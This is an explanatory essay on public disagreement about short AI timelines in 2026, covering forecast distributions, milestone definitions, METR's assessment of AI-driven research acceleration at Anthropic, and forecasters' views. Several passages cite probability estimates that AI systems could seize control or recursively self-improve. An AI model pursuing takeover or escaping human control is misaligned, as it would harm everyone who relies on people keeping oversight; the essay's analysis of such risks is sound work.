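# Short AI timelines in public debate: what is claimed, and what it costs to act before the claims are tested

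## What does it mean to say that AI is three years away?

An AI timeline is a person's set of probabilities for when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability. Researchers, company leaders and commentators publicly disagree about timelines, with answers ranging from "it is already here" to "not for decades". They mostly argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI with broadly human-level ability, and superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. The dispute intensified in November 2026, after METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

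Someone who says "AI is three years away" has not specified what that AI will be able to do or how likely they think it is to arrive in any given year.

### One belief, several dates

Suppose a forecaster, writing at the end of 2026, is predicting when one fixed milestone will arrive. She gives it a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2029. She gives a 30% chance to the years 2030 through 2040, and the remaining 20% to its arriving after 2040 or never.

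She can tell a journalist that it could come next year, because she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance of that. She can also say "I expect 2029", because the end of 2029 is her median, the date by which she thinks it is as likely as not to have arrived. And she can say that it may take over 14 years, because she gives that a one-in-five chance. Someone who read these remarks in separate articles might think that an alarmist and a sceptic were disagreeing, or that one person had changed her mind.

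Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2027, because nearly all of the first 35% of her probability falls in that year, while 2028 and 2029 share 15%. Her average date is later than both her mode and her median. If her late arrival dates centre on 2060, the average falls in the second half of 2036, and if she allows for "never", she has no average date. People who call a timeline "short" usually mean that its median is close. A median within about three years is a reasonable cut-off, and hers only just meets it.

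It is also worth asking what happens to her forecast if 2027 passes quietly. It has not failed, since she gave that outcome 65%. But she must now rescale what is left, and if she learned nothing else during the year and spreads the 2030s evenly, her median jumps from the end of 2029 to the middle of 2036. (In practice she would have learned a good deal else.)

Real timelines tend to have this lopsided shape, with a long tail of late dates. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a 10% chance that coding would be fully automated by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. His median is five years after the 10% date and more than fifty years before the 90% date. Crowd forecasts show the same pattern. In August 2025, the crowd forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested,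 and publicly announced?* (2020) had a median of April 2027, with the middle half of the probability between January 2026 and June 2030 and 2.3% beyond the year 2200. Those dates are now stale.

Confusing a mode with a median has already led to disputed news coverage. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the whole team thought 2027 was close to the most likely year, but that the median of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved later by publication. When the group released a new model that December, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* compared the old "most likely year" with the new model's dates in the 2030s and described a delay. The group objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines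 forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that journalists had compared an old mode with a new median, and had credited Kokotajlo with results that came from Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had indeed moved later, from 2028 to December 2030.

Many forecasts are also conditional. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI will probably surpass human AI researchers at some point in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Dropping such a condition can change whether an event is likely. For example, someone might give an event in 2027 a 60% chance if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if somebody does, and put the chance of a slowdown at 30%. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%, so she thinks the event is more likely than not only if nobody slows down. A slowdown would also make the conditional forecast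 nearly impossible to score, since nobody would see what would have happened without it.

### Which AI?

The choice of milestone can matter more than the choice of forecaster. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for a version of the question about human occupations. Occupations are made of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except as an effect of the wording. Eight definitions recur in the current debate, running roughly from weakest to strongest, though some concern breadth across many kinds of work and others depth in one.

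Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, has the lowest bar with a precise test. Its "weakly general AI" question first carried the title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, and in that wording a single system must do four things:

- pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize;
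- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd questions, where common sense is necessary to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, in less than 100 hours of play.

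The system must also be unified enough to explain its own answers, so a bundle of specialist programs does not qualify. A public demonstration or a credible statement from the developers is enough to resolve the question, and if there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts vote. This definition of weak AGI requires broad mental competence, but it does not require the system to be reliable or to work unsupervised across a whole job.

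Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a graded scale for AGI in 2023. "Emerging" AGI is "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human" at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. ChatGPT and Gemini already met that standard in 2024, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. "Competent" AGI must match the 50th percentile of skilled humans. The 2025 update of the DeepMind paper still placed existing systems at the "emerging" level, according to Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*. But the DeepMind researchers did not fix which tasks count, how many make a system general, or how to measure the human standard, as Scientific American noted. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same system had become competent, with no agreed test to settle it.

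The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term AGI and defines narrower milestones instead. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines one of these, the Automated Coder (AC), as arriving when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach this point without laying anyone off. Under the more technical definition in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, AC systems working alone on 5% of an AI project's computing power would get as much coding done as the project's human coders would without AI. The earlier *AI 2027* forecasts were for a harder milestone, the "superhuman coder", equivalent to making every coder as good as the best one, 30 times faster, and 30 times as numerous, so they are not interchangeable with forecasts for AC.

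Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award-winning AI scientist, sets a much broader standard for AGI. His definition, which Todd quotes, requires a system to do nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. A system that wrote excellent code but could not see a project through over several weeks would not qualify. The definition leaves open which people the system must match, and matching an average adult is much easier than matching a specialist.

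A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) does not need that breadth. By Lifland and colleagues' definition, a company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Beyond an AC's skills, a SAR needs what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. A SAR could well come before AGI in Hinton's sense. It gets so much attention because it would drive recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI systems, which then speed it up further.

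Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* specifies that such a system, if placed in the present-day economy with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not do all these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power.

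The same group defines a superintelligence as an AI that is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Player ratings would measure this gap in chess. Law and management have no comparable scale, so agreement that an AI had crossed the line would probably rest on judgement.

These milestones are not evenly spaced, and much of the disagreement about 2027 is about the time between them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a SAR leads quickly to TED-AI or superintelligence, because the company can use it to build better AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that people with long timelines usually dispute this step. They expect progress in other fields to be limited by things like data collection, and evidence that AI speeds up AI research does not address that. In December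 2025, Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow an AC within three years.

### Two yardsticks

Many forecasters extrapolate from METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. It fits a curve for how success falls as the tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which an agent should succeed at a chosen rate, generally 50% or 80%. METR says it uses over a hundred tasks, in a description Twyman quotes in *Daily AI Report from D.C.* A 50% horizon of four hours means the agent has about even odds on a task that takes a skilled person four hours. It does not mean that the agent works alone for four hours, or that it could take over half of somebody's job. Kokotajlo has pointed out that METR's longer tasks tended to have more skilled people setting the human times, and that the curve-fitting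 can occasionally lower a model's horizon when the model improves. A bigger problem is deciding what horizon a milestone requires. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that he had cut the 80% horizon he thinks an AC needs from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. He had no measurement to show which number was right. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tasks a machine can grade are tidier than real work, so the horizon overstates what AI can do inside a company. He relies on internal data from OpenAI and Google, which are much closer to ordinary work than METR's tasks are. The AI Futures Project accepts that the measure has flaws, and as of April still thought it the best single piece of evidence on coding.

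The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one score per model. Epoch estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that took different tests. This helps when older tests become too easy to separate the best systems. The index can show whether progress has sped up or slowed down, but its points have no natural unit and no score marks the arrival of AGI. A model's score is weak evidence of whether it can choose a good research question or finish a month-long project. The conclusions also depend on which models are included. METR's November estimate used AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, and data that outsiders cannot see, as the blog Noahpinion pointed out in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence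 explosion?* According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could still fit a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, but including Anthropic's unreleased models rules that reading out.

### From the laboratory to the economy

Almost all of these milestones describe what a system could do, so forecasting them is not the same as forecasting jobs or output. Mowshowitz separates the time until a system with given abilities exists from the time until it affects the physical world. Under the definition of TED-AI, for example, the system could automate 95% of remote jobs after three months of preparation, but there may not be enough computing power to run it in all of them. An AC or a SAR could exist inside one company while every other employer carried on as before.

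OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", sounds more economic, but it still describes performance, and a system could meet it before many firms had adopted it. The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky's term "transformative AI", which Todd also discusses, refers to the effect itself, a social and economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Todd sees it as a drawback that the term doesn't specify which systems would bring about such a change.

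Some forecasters try to predict AI's economic effect directly by extrapolating revenue. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* starts from about $20 billion a year for the leading AI companies, growing 4.1-fold annually, and reaches $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031. Its forecasters give this method some weight, but they admit that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off and that nobody knows what revenue would correspond to AGI. Revenue does measure what customers pay for, though, which neither the time horizon nor the ECI does. A SAR could arrive in 2027 without any unusual change in the employment figures for 2028. An AI well short of every AGI definition above "emerging" could also displace many workers in a trade whose tasks happen to suit it.

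## Who says it is already here, who says within three years, and who says later?

In late 2026, some well-informed people said AGI had already arrived, some expected it within a few years, and others expected it around 2040. Some of them disagree about how fast AI is improving, while others agree on most of the facts but define AGI differently.

### Already here

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in February, makes a careful argument that AGI has arrived in the form of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Chen, Belkin and colleagues start from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Erika Johnson's account of the article for the University of California, they look for both breadth and depth,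 meaning strong rather than superficial performance in many domains, including mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work.

Chen and his co-authors devote much of their argument to rejecting requirements that people tend to add to general intelligence. They say a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, because people aren't, even in their own specialities. It need not master every field, since nobody does. It need not work the way a brain works or exceed human ability, which would make it a superintelligence. Nor do they require autonomy. They concede that current LLMs do not form their own goals, and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to set a task. But they think an oracle that gave accurate answers only when questioned would still be intelligent. They say much the same about the lack of a body, and point out that the physicist Stephen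 Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what a Turing test checks. (In March 2025 another group at the University of California San Diego found that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans.) The middle tier is expert performance: gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans ever manage. Chen and colleagues think the best current models have reached the first two tiers. They don't think any single test settles the matter, but they want to judge machines' intelligence the way we judge other people's, by what they say and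 do.

Several readers of the philosophy news site Daily Nous were unconvinced. Commenting on the site's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin replied that behaviour cannot be enough, because an enormous table pairing everything a judge might type with a good stored answer would pass any typed test, and nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin thinks we infer intelligence in other people partly because we know they produce their answers in something like the way we do, so being more cautious about a machine that engineers built to produce answers is not bias. A related complaint is that Chen and colleagues treat humans and LLMs as equally mysterious, when we know a good deal about how LLMs work because people designed them.

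This may well be right about minds, but it matters less for timelines, because the milestones forecasters use, such as the Automated Coder or TED-AI, are mostly about performance. If Maudlin's table could somehow do every job in a software company, the programmers would be in the same position whether or not it understood anything.

Two other objections matter more. Will Conner, another commenter, suggested that general intelligence plausibly requires a system to carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals when its situation changes, and pursue them adaptively. He thought the oracle comparison answered this far too quickly. Daniel Story noticed that the article's definition seems to shift. It begins with almost everything humans can do mentally, but when critics say that some of those tasks involve controlling a body, the authors call this requirement anthropocentric, although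 their own definition used humans as the measure.

*Turing cycles* (2026) adds that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because OpenAI defines AGI by autonomy and economic value. Chen and colleagues explicitly do not require autonomy, and they regard profitability as a possible result of intelligence, not part of it. Their conclusion is therefore not about OpenAI's milestone.

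Chen and colleagues say that LLMs' tendency to invent facts does not disqualify them, since people have false memories and cognitive biases. Elisa Freschi answered on Daily Nous that LLMs can make mistakes of a completely different type from human ones. Another reader added that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her knowledge runs out, while an LLM's errors are hard to predict. If two workers have the same error rate, the one who knows when to ask for help may be easier to employ. This is a serious objection to treating weak AGI as a substitute for staff, but not much of an objection to weak AGI itself, which does not require reliability.

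### Did somebody lower the bar?

Some people who worked every day with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 after their release in February 2026 also decided that AGI was here. One argument for this compared the models with what people would have expected of AGI in 2018, before the first capable LLMs. They would have expected it to reason about new things, make plans, achieve goals, and make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do. The new models plainly did the first three. They could not do physical tasks such as making a sandwich, but that arguably reflected the lack of a suitable robot more than a lack of intelligence.

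An obvious objection is that enthusiasts lowered the standard for AGI until existing systems met it. In 2018, many people would also have expected AGI to keep learning from experience, and to see and move about in the world. Those who declared in February that AGI had arrived largely admitted this. A standard is hard to check when people reconstruct it from memory eight years later, after seeing the system they are using it to judge.

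The dispute grew louder in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. On 6 September Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted "AGI has arrived." Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. He accused Huang of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus was right about this, because Nvidia sells the hardware that AI systems run on and Huang had set no condition that Astra could have failed.

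Forrester, a research and advisory firm, made a better attempt. It had published its criteria in August 2025, thirteen months earlier, so it could not have fitted them to Astra. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals on its own in many domains and can learn new skills, work with people and other machines, and make its own software tools. It expected AGI to arrive in four stages, with the first, "competent" AGI, arriving between 2026 and 2030.

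Forrester relied heavily on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that people can manage but AI systems had done very badly at. About six months earlier, frontier models had scored around 1% or less. Astra scored 62.7% in a standard harness (the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and stores its notes) and wrote its own programming libraries as it played. It scored 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing memory.

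These two scores describe the same model, so the 37 points between them are not progress over time. The 99.9% is the better measure of what Astra can do with good engineering around it. The 62.7% is a fairer guide to how it compares with other companies' models, and probably to how it performs without that engineering. Even the lower score is a very large improvement, but the improvement is at games, and what Astra learned while playing them did not last beyond the run.

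Forrester concluded that AGI is here and "just barely competent". It judged that Astra only just qualifies on learning, and had no doubts about its ability to build tools. It considered collaboration the weak point, because Astra does not negotiate trade-offs, adapt to somebody's preferences over months or build up shared context as a colleague would.

Forrester deserves credit for setting its bar in advance, but its first stage of AGI requires much less than its definition of AGI. A system reaches the first stage if it works effectively in one specific domain under close supervision, whereas the definition describes a system that acts autonomously across domains. A sceptic could therefore accept all of Forrester's findings about Astra and still conclude that AGI, as Forrester defines it, has not arrived.

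Forrester also accuses the sceptics of the opposite fault, setting the bar for AGI too high. Marcus had helped to write a definition of AGI but then, according to Forrester, switched to ten requirements taken from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. Chen and colleagues make a similar complaint about industry leaders, who in their view demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries that we do not expect of individual people. The complaint is partly fair, but some of what the sceptics ask for is within ordinary human ability, such as learning from experience and remembering last month's work.

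The case that weak AGI has arrived is good, because weak AGI requires only broad competence. Critics mostly don't dispute the systems' performance, but argue that it does not amount to intelligence or that AGI used to mean more. A system could still meet Chen and colleagues' definition and fail a precise test. Metaculus' test, for example, allows fewer than ten SAT mathematics exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the internet might well break that rule. The evidence these writers offer does not come close to showing that AGI is here under more demanding definitions, such as Geoffrey Hinton's or OpenAI's.

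The claim that AGI is already here is compatible with AI improving quickly, slowly or not at all from now on. Two people could agree that AGI arrived in February 2026, while one expects superintelligence in 2027 and the other in 2060. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is some evidence about speed, but it is the same evidence for someone who refuses to call Astra AGI. Forrester advises its clients to write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard instead of "frontier model", and to ask what they would do if the next stage came next year. The question is sensible, but the new label gives them no reason to expect the next stage that soon.

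### Within three years

On 16 November 2026, Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if developers do not slow down. By superintelligence he meant AI systems much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, previously ran safety at the US government's AI institute, and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

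His one in three is the chance that the systems exist, and he has given separate estimates of the risk that they seize control. He puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions that would slow them. In lectures earlier that month, which appear in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he spoke of a "high risk" of takeover within three years, and of "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expects and hopes that the world will avoid that pace.

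Christiano told his audience that he has no quantitative model behind these figures and no reference class of similar events, so any number is somebody's subjective opinion. The figures are still worth considering, but a difference between 30% and 40% doesn't reflect a measurement. A one-in-three chance within a year also leaves a two-in-three chance that it takes longer, and his median can't be worked out from it.

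The AI Futures Project went further six days before that interview. Lifland and colleagues had all come to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. They assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development by much. Until then, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates had been the earliest in the group, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

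Later that month, Kokotajlo discussed his view with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Patel introduces Kokotajlo as expecting superintelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo himself was more cautious, calling the full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not" in 2027 and saying it might be 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress would more likely than not accelerate a lot after that.

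These people's views partly depend on the same evidence and on one another. Lifland and colleagues name the METR report on Anthropic as the biggest reason they changed their minds. Christiano also cites it, along with AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science, in the passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. A day after that interview, the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that the interview had contributed to his own timelines getting shorter, and that "monumentally transformative things" might well happen within months. He gave no probability and named no milestone, so it would be hard to say later whether he had been right. If METR's estimate were badly wrong, all three would have to reconsider their views.

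The most alarmed forecasters are not typical, even among people who worry about AI. Mother Jones calls the possibility of an AI overthrowing a government by May 2027 an outlier, and reports that most of the AI safety community still thinks such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. It also describes that community as a small world. It quotes warnings from both Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who is married to him.

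The leaders of AI companies tend to give dates without probabilities. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI could come in two to three years, which would mean 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* cites an interview in The Wall Street Journal Magazine for this, and notes that his previous estimate was three to five years. In April he had listed what was still missing: continued learning from new experience, better memory, and reasoning that does not fail on simple things after succeeding on hard ones. His forecast therefore seems to assume that these problems will be solved. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he intended some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology seriously. He may believe what he said, but I would hesitate to treat "two to three years"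 as a median.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" to mean a great many copies of an AI that works at the level of the most capable people. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he gave this a 90% chance of arriving within ten years, and expected it within a few years and possibly that same year, according to Mowshowitz's notes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. These estimates are consistent, since the first describes the far end of his distribution and the second its middle. His main doubt concerned work that nobody can easily check. Even if the geniuses failed to appear, he thought AI would do all the work whose results can be checked, such as much of programming.

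### Later

Some people who expect AI to bring dramatic change put their median date for it in the 2030s or 2040s. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's current dates, and prefers Lifland's later numbers to Kokotajlo's.

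He thinks AI is in a sense already clever enough for most knowledge work, but is held back because it gets confused, loses track of its situation, invents things, and is poor at acting on its own initiative. He expects these faults to fade at about the rate the METR trend suggests. His dates stretch far into the future because he sees several ways this expectation could be wrong. Improvement may be harder at the top of the human range than at the bottom, since there is less training data from people at the top. Clever note-taking may not be able to fix a poor memory. He also expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028, which could slow progress by more than he currently thinks. His dates beyond 2045 mostly allow for the possibility that he is fundamentally wrong. He describes recursive self-improvement, which could bring his dates forward, as one of the biggest blank spots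 in his model.

Alexander then gives even odds that AI will be obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within four years of AGI, and even odds that it will actually be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of AGI. So he thinks AI will probably surpass the geniuses before it does half of those jobs.

Erdil is harder to place because his median for full automation is 2040, yet he gives roughly a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. He doesn't seem to think AI is overhyped, since he also expects that by the end of 2027 it will be able to beat any game on Steam, the video game store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

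That view has defenders. Naam, who prefers companies' internal data to benchmarks, argues that the gap between the forecasts and the real research tasks AI can handle at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. This argument counts against the 2027 dates, but someone could accept it and still expect AGI in the early 2030s. The 2023 survey of AI academics predates all the systems in this dispute, so it is weak evidence of what those academics would answer now.

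The table below lists the main claims. Where the condition is blank, the speaker stated no condition with that claim, though one may still apply.

| Speaker and date | Milestone | Claim | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, February 2026 | General intelligence, without perfection or autonomy | Already here | |
| Jensen Huang, September 2026 | "AGI", undefined | Already here | |
| Forrester, September 2026 | "Competent" AGI: effective in one domain under close supervision | Already here, barely | |
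| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence: much better than humans at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year | Developers do not slow down |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | AI companies do not slow down substantially |
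| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI, roughly human-level AI | 2028 or 2029, no probability | |
| Dario Amodei, February 2026 | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | 90% within ten years | |
| Scott Alexander, before November 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | |
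| AI academics, 2023 survey | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 | |

### How much of this is real disagreement?

We can compare the claims in pairs and ask whether the two speakers would still disagree if they used the same milestone.

Chen and colleagues think AGI is here, and Hassabis thinks it is two or three years away, but they might agree about nearly everything today's systems can and cannot do. Both accept that the systems perform at expert level on hard problems and still make errors. Hassabis also requires AGI to learn continuously and behave consistently, while Chen and colleagues do not. If each adopted the other's definition, each could probably accept the other's date, so they disagree almost entirely about how to define AGI.

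Christiano's forecast nearly agrees with the more cautious end of the AI Futures Project's range. He gives a one-in-three chance of AI that outdoes people at almost everything. For TED-AI, the closer match to what he described, the project's range starts at 35% and its deadline falls about six weeks after his. Both forecasts assume that nobody slows down. They look further apart because the project also announced that the intelligence explosion is coming in 2027 after all, but that announcement mainly concerns a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can be narrower than what Christiano described.

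Alexander and the AI Futures Project do disagree, or did when he wrote. TED-AI has to match top experts, so it is harder to build than an AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Forecasters who agreed about AI should therefore give TED-AI the lower probability. But Alexander gave the easier milestone 25% by 2027, while Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI 35–65% before 2028. Some of the difference may come from timing, since he wrote without the METR report, and some from their condition about a slowdown. If he meant the start of 2027, his figure for the end of that year would be higher and the gap would be smaller.

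People disagree more about the chance that AI arrives late than the headlines suggest. Amodei's 90% within ten years leaves a 10% chance that his geniuses arrive after early 2036 or never. Alexander leaves a 25% chance that AGI arrives after 2045 or never, although his AGI is, if anything, easier to build. Both men can say that AI might transform the world within a few years, but Alexander takes far more seriously the possibility that he will grow old without seeing it. That difference ought to affect how willing each of them is to make commitments that only make sense if AI comes soon.

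The exchange between Kokotajlo and Erdil is the clearest case of two people forecasting the same thing. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Their dates of 2027 and 2040 aren't directly comparable, because 2027 is when Kokotajlo expects AI to take over AI research, while 2040 is Erdil's median for full automation, which requires a good deal more.

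They both said that the difference between 20% and 60% was not huge, and that either number means the world needs a plan it does not have. They are surely right as far as planning goes, because even a 20% chance of something so drastic justifies a plan. But the difference could easily decide whether somebody leaves university or sells a house.

Erdil traces the disagreement to the likelihood of what researchers call a software-only singularity. In this scenario, the supply of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but better AI systems use it so much more efficiently that they build better systems again, and the loop runs long enough to fit something like ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he does not think the existing evidence can support a high probability. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

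## What evidence lies behind the forecasts for 2027?

Most of the new evidence that shortened timelines in November 2026 came from inside one company, Anthropic. The argument from this evidence to 2027 starts with an index on which Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they used to. METR then judged that most of the extra speed comes from using AI to do AI research. The AI Futures Project extrapolated from there to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, and it assumes in its model that such a system would soon lead to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Each step of the argument rests less on data than the one before, and critics have attacked every part of it.

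### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration AI had caused, and whether anything was likely to stop it. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November.

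Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of headcount and computing power, measures of how efficient its algorithms had become, staff surveys, and what it spends on running AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. According to METR's list, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic withheld a small number of items as too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, so it relied on the company's records of what they can do.

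METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Critics quoted by Mother Jones worry that METR can't do much to check a company whose cooperation it needs. That worry is fair in general, but METR shows little sign of flattering Anthropic here. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 for one of the indicators from its figures. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mowshowitz reports that the METR team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

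The factor of two matters because Anthropic has written it into its safety rules. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic crosses the threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted text, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the early-warning threshold.

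Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks".

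Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the unpublished evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. It may, but METR also says that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to put it together. Outsiders have no good reason to count that evidence in favour of either side.

### Are the models improving twice as fast?

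Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The conclusion covers only "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

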